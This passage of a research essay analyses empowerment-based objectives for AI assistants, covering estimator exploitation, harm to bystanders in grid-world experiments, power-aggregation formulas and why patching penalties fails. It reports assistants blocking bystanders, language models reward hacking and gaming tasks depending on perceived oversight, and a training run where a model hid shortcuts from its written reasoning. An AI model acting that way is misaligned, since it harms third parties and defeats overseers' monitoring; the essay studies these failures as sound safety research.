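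Designers could also keep a separate estimator, trained on other data, that never affects the reward. If the rewarded estimate rises while the separate one stays flat, the assistant is probably exploiting an error. Poole and colleagues' analysis suggests a convenient version of this check for contrastive estimators. The best matching score does not depend on the number of candidates, so designers can train with 256 candidates and test with 65,536, which raises the ceiling on the estimate to 16 bits. Comparing every action in the test batch with every outcome takes about 4.3 billion comparisons, which is practical for an occasional test but not for every training step.

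The separate estimator becomes less useful as a check when designers use it to choose between assistants. If they test 100 equally good versions and the estimator has a random error of 1 bit, the highest score will be about 2.5 bits too high on average. The estimator also measures empowerment, so it would give high scores to an Ant that poses or a board of useless switches.

Distance-aware measures address the posing problem directly. Park and colleagues reward the robot for moving in the direction that its skill label specifies:

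maximize E[(φ(end) − φ(start)) · z], where ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

The function φ turns each state into a list of numbers. The constraint keeps the distance between two lists from exceeding the distance between their states, so the robot can score well only by changing its state a lot. The robot learned to travel, and the method beat earlier ones on coverage in five simulated environments and on seven later tasks.

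For an assistant, distance is a poor measure of importance. Signing a contract moves a pen only a few centimetres, but it can matter far more than throwing a chair across a room. Even for robots, *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) warns that maximizing distance can produce simple or trivial behaviours. Its method gives more credit for changes that are hard to bring about, but people don't necessarily want those either. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control particular variables with few side effects on the rest. A designer could similarly give an assistant credit for a person's control over doors but not dust, though someone would have to decide in advance which variables matter.

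Limiting optimization may help more than improving the estimate, and one way to limit it is to cap the reward. Suppose the designer caps it at 3 bits by using a contrastive estimate with only eight candidates, and the person uses all the histories equally often. The working doors, which allowed 13 histories (3.7 bits), then score 2.51 bits, and the board of useless switches, which allowed 512 (9 bits), scores 2.99. With soft maximization at β_r = 5, the odds in favour of the board fall from about 95 million to one to about five to one. Opening the doors for someone who was locked in still earns most of the available reward.

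The board still scores higher, because the ceiling compresses the scores without changing their order. Developers can also stop training early or penalize large departures from behaviour that people have already checked. Either would give the assistant less opportunity to find errors in the estimate. But the estimate may keep rising after the assistant has stopped helping, so developers would need other evidence, such as whether people are getting what they want, to decide when to stop training.

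## When empowering one person takes power from another

An assistant could measure its user's power without error and still do harm, because the measure leaves out everyone else. Suppose a manager and a colleague each need one of four meeting rooms, and the colleague books first. The colleague has 2 bits of empowerment, and the manager, who picks from the remaining three, has about 1.58. If the manager's scheduling assistant reserves all four rooms until the manager decides, the manager's empowerment rises to 2 bits and the colleague's falls to zero. The assistant's objective gives the colleague no weight, so it takes 2 bits of empowerment from the colleague to gain 0.42 bits for the manager.

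Yang and colleagues call this effect bystander disempowerment, where a bystander is someone the assistant affects but does not serve. They define it by comparing two assistants in the same environment:

disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode with later steps discounted. The user and the bystander follow the same rules of behaviour in both cases, so any difference comes from the assistant. The definition covers losses that a reachability penalty would miss. For example, if a robot carries someone from room to room, that person can still reach every room but has no influence over which one comes next.

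Yang and colleagues also prove when such losses must occur. They call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference assistant does, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit. The bystander then loses at least 5 bits, and ends up worse off unless the assistant's other behaviour makes up the loss. This is little more than addition, because the theorem assumes a limit on the bystander's total gains elsewhere. It still shows that the harm depends on how often an assistant takes such opportunities, not only on whether they exist, but nobody can count the trade-offs before training the assistant.

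### Losses to bystanders in small grid worlds

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grid worlds. Each contains walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander follow planned routes to their own goals, earn a point on arrival and then get a new goal. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment over the next three moves or to help with the goal it infers the user has. Neither objective includes the bystander. The baseline for comparison is an assistant that acts at random.

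The table shows the share of randomly generated layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

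The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. There, maximizing empowerment did much less damage than pursuing an inferred goal, so empowerment objectives aren't the only ones with this problem. Greater capability didn't always increase the harm. An empowerment-maximizing assistant that could move any box harmed bystanders less often than one that could move only boxes next to it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

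The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it has less reason to stop them.

In the layouts with the largest losses, one assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stayed inside it. A third left a bystander boxed into a corner because the user never had a goal there.

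The last case counts as disempowerment only because the reference assistant moves boxes at random. It will sometimes free the bystander, so an assistant that leaves the box alone does worse by comparison. Compared with a null policy, in which the assistant does nothing, leaving the box alone would not reduce the bystander's power. In the fourth set of layouts, the random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander now and then, which makes the trained one look better.

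The percentages are also hard to interpret as a measure of harm. Any drop counts under the definition, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%. Yang and colleagues' published algorithm for estimating empowerment also departs from their definition of it. The algorithm varies only the first of the three moves, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random. An assistant that always stepped into a doorway as the bystander approached could therefore seem less obstructive than it was. The experiments are good evidence that bystander disempowerment can arise without anyone intending it, but they don't show how common or severe it would be outside the grid.

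### Adding the bystander's empowerment

One fix is to have the assistant maximize the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 further layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106 layouts, the combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. It also significantly increased the bystander's reward and significantly reduced the user's.

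Yang and colleagues credit the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), but *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* defines joint empowerment differently, as the channel capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state. The two definitions can give different values. Suppose two people at opposite ends of a staircase each decide at random whether to flip a switch for the same light. Together their actions determine whether the light is on, so their joint empowerment under the 2020 definition is 1 bit. Neither person's action alone helps predict whether it is on, so their individual scores sum to zero.

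Neither total depends on how people share the control. With a plain sum, an assistant can take 2 bits from a bystander whenever that gives the user more than 2. Unequal weights would only change how much the user must gain to offset the bystander's loss, and as Yang and colleagues note, the measure doesn't determine what the weights should be.

### Giving the least powerful the most weight

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that makes such trades harder. If I is one person's goal-attainment power in bits, the power of the whole group is

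P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with one term in the sum for each person. The parameter ξ is positive and sets how strongly the formula resists inequality. When ξ is 1, someone who can choose among k certain outcomes adds 1/k to the sum, so the total is dominated by the people with the fewest options. A small gain for a person with 1 bit counts eight times as much as the same gain for a person with 4.

| User's power (bits) | Bystander's power (bits) | Plain sum | P with ξ = 1 |
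|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.02 |

The plain sum ranks the last row highest and P ranks it lowest. Heitzig and Potham derive the form of P from axioms, as they do for their measure of individual power. For example, P must not depend on which person has which amount of power, adding a person with unlimited power must not change it, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise it. The axioms don't determine ξ. In their 2025 paper, they chose 1 because at that value no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two things.

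The arithmetic is short. Two people with 1 bit each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the sum. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so even unlimited power for the other cannot bring the total below where it started. In general, no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can compensate as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this protects a person's last choice against gains to one other person, but not against gains to two. Raising two others from 1 bit to slightly over 2 bits each is enough to justify taking it. Protecting it against gains to a million others would require ξ of about 20, but an assistant with that setting would give an extra tenth of a bit to one person who has 2 bits rather than a whole extra bit to each of 700,000 people who have 3.

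The guarantee has other gaps, whatever the value of ξ. It assumes that the others each already have 1 bit. If one person has 1 bit and another has none, swapping their positions leaves P unchanged, so the assistant can raise P by taking the first person's only choice and giving the second person slightly more than 1 bit. The guarantee also covers only a drop to zero. With ξ = 1, the assistant could cut someone from 1 bit to 0.1 if that raised another person from 1 bit to 4. Under Heitzig and Potham's usual setting for individual power, a two-way switch that goes where the person wants 73% of the time is worth 0.1 bits.

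As long as a weaker person keeps their last bit of power, the formula lets the assistant shift power from them to a stronger person, provided the stronger person gains enough extra options to offset the loss. If someone with 20 options loses one, the assistant can offset this by giving two more to another person with 20, or five more to a person with 40. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might redistribute power between people.

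The formula usually favours an equal split when the assistant has something to divide, such as money. The exception is a resource that does little until someone has a lot of it. Suppose a course of medicine works only if one patient takes all of it, and a cured patient gains 3 bits while an untreated one has none. Splitting the medicine leaves both patients with 0 bits and P at −1. Giving it all to one patient raises P to −0.17, so the assistant does that, which seems right. But P is the same whichever patient gets the medicine, even if one of them owns it.

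None of this has been tested on a group. Heitzig and Potham's only learning experiment had a single simulated person, so running their objective on Disempower-Grid would be a natural next step.

### Who is on the list

Heitzig and Potham's model sums over a list of people that it takes as given. They expect disputes over who counts as human and over population ethics, which concerns how to compare groups of different sizes. The formula makes these disputes urgent because every additional person with limited power lowers P. P is 1 for two people with 2 bits of power each and 0.42 for three. An optimizer that could affect the size of the group would have a reason to prevent births.

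How a death affects P depends on how the designer keeps the list. If a dead person stays on it with 0 bits, killing someone sharply lowers P. If the dead are removed, P rises when the least powerful person dies. In a group with 2, 2 and 0 bits, removing the third person raises P from −0.58 to 1. A system would get the same increase if it could reclassify that person as outside its responsibility, so the optimizer must not be able to change the list.

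Designers need to consider more people than an assistant's users. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants also involved people who had never used them, for instance because a user's mailbox contained their details or a microphone picked up their voice. Of the 118 risks it catalogued, 32 had a response that someone had built or tested, 70 had only proposed responses, and 16 had neither. Some of these risks would not register as a loss of power. If an assistant infers from a user's messages that a friend is ill, the friend can still do everything they could do before, at least until somebody acts on the information.

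An assistant that counts bystanders must also model them. Yang and colleagues point out that even their simple sum assumes the assistant knows what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd. The bystanders might tell it, but they would need a way to do so. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but those people rarely received notice or had any way to challenge what an agent had done.

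### Serving one principal among many people

An assistant that maximized P would often leave its user to help someone with less power. If its user had 5 bits and a stranger had 1, a small gain for the stranger would count 16 times as much as the same gain for the user. In a negotiation, the assistant might reveal its user's lowest acceptable price to a poorer buyer. Harms's measure of corrigibility has the opposite problem, because it counts only the principal's power.

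Heitzig and Potham sketch a compromise in an appendix. The assistant serves its principal, and could learn what they want as in an assistance game, but it may take only actions that it expects to keep the group's power from falling below its present level in the long run. This limit applies to the group, not to each person. If a user and a bystander each have 2 bits of power and the assistant raises the user to 6, the rule lets it cut the bystander to about 1.05. And if a flood is about to reduce everyone's power whatever the assistant does, the rule permits no action.

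Protecting each person separately avoids the first of these faults. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways to make a learning agent take account of others, using the rewards those others could expect rather than their empowerment. One version gives each person a weight, and another scores the agent by whoever ends up worst off. A third penalizes the agent for leaving others worse off than at the start but gives it no credit for leaving them better off.

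The third version suits an assistant with one principal, because it penalizes harm to strangers without requiring the assistant to serve them. With a penalty weight above about 0.21 on the colleague's lost bits, the scheduling assistant would stop reserving all four rooms. A large enough gain for the manager would still outweigh the penalty. An absolute ban on reducing other people's options would not work either, because it would forbid booking even one room or buying the last seat on a train.

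The assistant needs a way to tell which losses other people have to accept. Guidance for Anthropic's Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others." A building code lets a new house block a neighbour's view but not weaken the neighbour's wall, even if the neighbour would miss the view more. People settled that by arguing about what neighbours owe each other, and they could not have settled it by measuring how many bits of empowerment each neighbour would lose.

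## Whether adding penalties can ever be enough

Most repairs to empowerment objectives start when someone finds a plan that scores well but hurts people. A designer then adds a penalty or changes a term to rule that plan out. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI gave a general reason to distrust such repairs in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital. If a search settles on a harmful plan because it scores well, banning that plan will tend to send the search to the most similar plan the ban doesn't cover.

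Yudkowsky's example is an AI that tries to make people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power it starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that. It moves on to cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on any list, then a separate machine to administer the heroin, then paying people to do it, and then advertising heroin to volunteers. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

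The AI starts with an objective U₁, and its best available plan, X₁, turns out to be harmful. The programmers subtract a penalty P₁ to get a new objective U₂, and the AI settles on a plan that seems fine. Once the AI is smarter, its options include X₂, which differs from X₁ just enough to avoid P₁. The patch seems to work until then, so the AI's good behaviour is weak evidence that the programmers have fixed the problem.

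The board of useless switches shows how many close variants a bad plan can have. Over three steps, the working doors score 3.7 bits and a board of seven switches scores 9. If the designer bans switches, seven levers or seven bells still score 9 bits. If the designer limits the number of such devices, two still beat the doors, because someone who can ring either of two bells or do nothing at each step has 27 possible histories, or about 4.8 bits. The designer would have to rule out every pair of things that a person could control but doesn't care about.

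The comments on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, include a historical example. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules made each fleet hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics produced the idea of using warships as the tenders, so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow this exchange. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged, to preserve the fleet's agility. Wargame players are expected to exploit the rules, so the case is better evidence about searches in general than about assistants.

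### What the repairs leave open

The table lists the main repairs to empowerment objectives and a gap that each one leaves.

| Problem | Penalty or repair | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Harms's formula rewards ruining the world | Drop the baseline it subtracts | The AI may gather power until its orders are clear |
| The assistant changes the person's values | Multiply the score by the similarity of old and new values | Large gains in power outweigh the penalty, and small steps cost almost nothing |
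| The assistant profits from changed values | Score plans as if values developed without its influence | Changes that happen as a side effect are free |
| The assistant hands over dangerous options | Charge heavily for periods of low power | The human model may underestimate the danger |
| The assistant makes irreversible changes | Penalize states that become unreachable | A new dangerous option costs nothing if the model predicts that nobody will use it |
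| The assistant disables its destroy button | Make it assume that it may become corrupt | Nobody has calculated the effect |
| The assistant spreads false beliefs | Penalize wrong beliefs about how other people will behave | Lies about anything else |
| The assistant exploits an estimator's errors | Use the lowest of several estimates | Errors that the estimators share |
| The assistant takes power from bystanders | Give the least powerful people the most weight | Losses above a person's last bit, and people missing from the list |

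Yudkowsky's argument that patches fail applies only under three conditions. The first is that the AI chooses plans for their consequences, or that some other search would find a similar plan for the same reason it found the original. An AI that fully maximizes empowerment meets this condition by definition, but the coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained hardly meets it, because it imitates existing text.

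Most current language models fall somewhere in between. They don't calculate a score before each reply, but reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns reward, and the resulting models can be quite strategic. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability, and on whether partial success earns points, whereas a crude habit would not vary with these conditions.

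The second condition is that there are too many options for anyone to list. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays almost the same role. Some of the small grids in experiments on empowerment are nearly as easy to check, but households and long conversations are not. A successful assistant also keeps giving people new options, so any list of the dangerous ones goes out of date.

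Finally, the designers must lack an exact statement of what they want. Chess programmers don't need to keep patching their definition of good play, because the rules define checkmate exactly. An empowerment objective replaces the whole of human values with a formula, but people want more from an assistant than measured power. The table exists because people judged some high-scoring plans bad by standards that the formulas don't contain. All three conditions therefore hold for a capable system that maximizes any of the published measures in the real world.

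One repair, goal-attainment power, dealt with many similar plans at once. It changes what earns a high score, so useless switches, levers and bells score low without a separate penalty for each. It still depends on the designers' list of goals and their model of the human.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

In his essay, Armstrong asks whether an AI could work out such general repairs itself. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its designer forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase and, after another patch, a red one. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the patches as examples and infer the general rule that it shouldn't break vases. More ambitiously, an AI might start from rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings, and infer that it shouldn't imprison small children.

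One commenter thought neural networks would tend to do this anyway, because training favours fairly smooth rules and a rule that protects only white vases is more complicated than one that protects all vases. Another pointed out that a child whose grandfather scolds him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break vases of other colours.

A third commenter replied that this works only when the rule the designer wants is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the theory that reward comes from the button press will often be simpler than any theory about what they meant. Armstrong accepted this point and no longer really agreed with the original essay.

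Designers patch an empowerment objective only after they notice a problem. Every patch therefore fits the simple but wrong rule "avoid whatever the designers notice" as well as it fits the intended rule, "don't raise the score without helping the person". Adding more patches of the same kind would not distinguish the two rules.

A learned concept may also have no clear meaning in unfamiliar cases. In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Byrnes had no idea how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower their pet turtle as much as possible. Byrnes expected an AI to learn about empowerment from everyday examples of people helping people, which wouldn't settle how the idea applies in a very strange future. Byrnes would rather write down a formula and train the AI on many worked examples of it, but the AI would then inherit any gaps in the formula.

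Experiments with language models give some support to the idea that a few narrow examples can teach a broad rule. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming the reward or grade for a task. The examples did only minor harm, but the rate of successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the success rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. Both effects were greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. If good examples spread in the same way, a modest set of patches could cover many cases. But the test tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the models didn't have to generalize nearly as far as from vases to children.

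In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, without any special training, each succeeded on more than half of the tasks where hacking required both serious harm and evading oversight. But there are signs that good behaviour spreads too. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, because complex tasks offer more ways to cheat than developers could block one at a time. However, we can't tell from a lower cheating rate which rule the models learned, because a model that had learned only to avoid detectable cheating would also improve on tests that count detected cases.

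Developers could find out why a bad trait spreads and remove the cause, instead of penalizing each form the trait takes. Yudkowsky describes an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may start throwing the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, which could help developers identify the ones to remove. But for an assistant that maximizes empowerment, the pressure may come from the objective itself.

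### Whether most goals converge on power

Cannell offers a reason to expect fewer bad optima in the first place. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* calls empowerment "maximally robust" against over-optimization because the best long-term plans for most reasonable goals converge on gaining power. Cannell later put the claim as a limit:

lim (γ → 1) f(Σ γᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ γᵗ V(wₜ))

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is what the person really values, P is a measure of power, and f finds the plan that maximizes the sum it is given. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the future counts almost as much as the present, and the best plan for gaining power approaches the best plan for V.

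Cannell also argues that because people's values change, errors in any model of those values grow over time. An AI that accounted for this would become maximally uncertain about what people will value in the distant future. Cannell holds that increasing people's empowerment is then the same as serving all those possible values.

Even in the limit, two plans can agree almost all the time and still differ greatly in value. Suppose someone has 1 unit of money, which grows by 10% a year, and cares only about what they spend over the next 50 years. Their best plan is to save for 49 years and then spend everything, about 107 units, in the last year. The best plan for power is to save in that year too. The two plans agree for 49 years out of 50, but the second is worth nothing to the person. A longer horizon increases both the share of the time the plans agree and the loss.

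The formula also assumes a measure of power P with the right property, but doesn't show that channel capacity or any other published measure has that property. None of the four goals in the hallway example leads to seeking the board of useless switches, although the board has the higher capacity. The argument from uncertainty has a similar gap, because the result depends on which values the AI considers possible. The board is very valuable if the AI thinks a person might want any particular sequence of switch positions, but worthless if it thinks they can only want to enter rooms.

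Cannell replies that designers are less likely to use bad approximations, and that these would hamper a selfish AI just as much. But a selfish AI that misjudged its own power would probably run out of money or fail at its tasks, and someone would notice. When an assistant misjudges another person's power, the harm falls on that person, and the assistant's score may keep rising.

A commenter objected that the lunar lander copilot hovered when the empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell attributed this to the settings and to a game too short for plans to converge. If the craft had limited fuel and its pilot could live for years after a safe landing, the most empowering plan would be to land. That is probably true of the lander, but the commenter answered that choosing the horizon is difficult. A short horizon is myopic, a long one favours hoarding, and a fixed cutoff can cause odd behaviour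 near the deadline. The commenter concluded that empowerment isn't safe to maximize. The convergence of plans does support helping people with the early stages of long plans, which is a more limited use than maximizing their power.

### Limits on how hard the assistant optimizes

If the measure fails under full maximization, designers can have the assistant maximize it less strongly. Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximization for this reason, and it also changes what penalties can achieve. Suppose an assistant has one helpful plan and 100 harmful ones that all score slightly higher, and the designer blocks the harmful plans one by one. The table gives the chance that the assistant chooses the helpful plan when the degree of maximization is 5.

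| Harmful plans blocked | Full maximizer | Soft maximizer, harmful plans score 1 bit higher | Soft maximizer, harmful plans score 0.1 bits higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 0% | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| 99 | 0% | 3% | 41% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first 99 penalties accomplish nothing against a full maximizer, but each one helps a little against a soft maximizer. An incomplete list is therefore useful against a soft maximizer if the flaw in the measure is small, though it helps very little if the flaw is as large as the one that favours the board of useless switches.

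Yudkowsky concludes that designers should list what an AI may do rather than what it may not, such as allowing an assistant only to open doors and move boxes. If such a list leaves something out, the assistant usually just fails to help, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions can let it do harm. However, an assistant limited to listed actions can no longer help in ways that nobody anticipated, as Salge and Polani's robot did by standing in a laser beam. It could still use a permitted action badly, for instance by moving boxes into a bystander's way.

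In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano agreed that maximizing something while ruling out bad results with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed." He therefore expected most reasonable researchers to work on other designs. One alternative is an agent that takes the actions its overseer would approve of, instead of maximizing an explicit goal. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that once someone specified in detail how such agents worked, they would also turn out to maximize something over a rich space of options.

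*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is closer to Christiano's view. It argues that people don't need to build AI systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see "optimized extremely hard," and that flawed motivations are less worrying at intermediate levels of capability. This argument supports assistants like the lunar lander copilot well, since empowerment was a small bonus added to another reward. It gives less support to Heitzig and Potham's proposal that a highly capable AI base all its decisions on human power, although soft maximization reduces the optimization pressure on their measure.

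### Relying on the principal to catch the rest

People might still notice the problems that penalties miss. Yudkowsky accepts that the story about happiness could end without disaster if the AI kept checking new kinds of plans with its users, never deceived its programmers and always let them edit its goals, but he wouldn't want to rely on this. Even a principal with a 90% chance of noticing each of ten independent gaps has only a 35% chance of noticing them all.

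Relying on the principal is also partly circular with an empowerment objective, because the penalties for changing people's values and giving them false beliefs are meant to preserve their ability to judge the assistant. If one of those penalties has a gap, the assistant may change what the principal notices or minds, and the principal may then approve of the result. Claude's users gave favourable ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs, which suggests that this can happen without the assistant planning it.

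Developers can also look for problems in a model's written reasoning, but training that acts on this reasoning can make it less reliable as evidence. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During training, terms related to reward-hacking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

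If the actual number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less often in the first run. That first run, which did not contribute to any production model, closely fits Yudkowsky's argument, because the nearest unblocked strategy was to take the same shortcut without writing about it. The pressure therefore made shortcuts harder for developers to find.

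Including some judges whom the assistant cannot influence can break the circle. Reviewers could record what a person wants before that person starts working with the assistant, and later compare the record with what the person then wants and has been able to do. They would have to decide which changes the person would have made without the assistant, but they would not be relying on a judgement that the assistant had already shaped. Since *Why do models task game* found that beliefs about oversight affect gaming, the reviews would be more informative if the assistant couldn't tell which conversations the reviewers would read.
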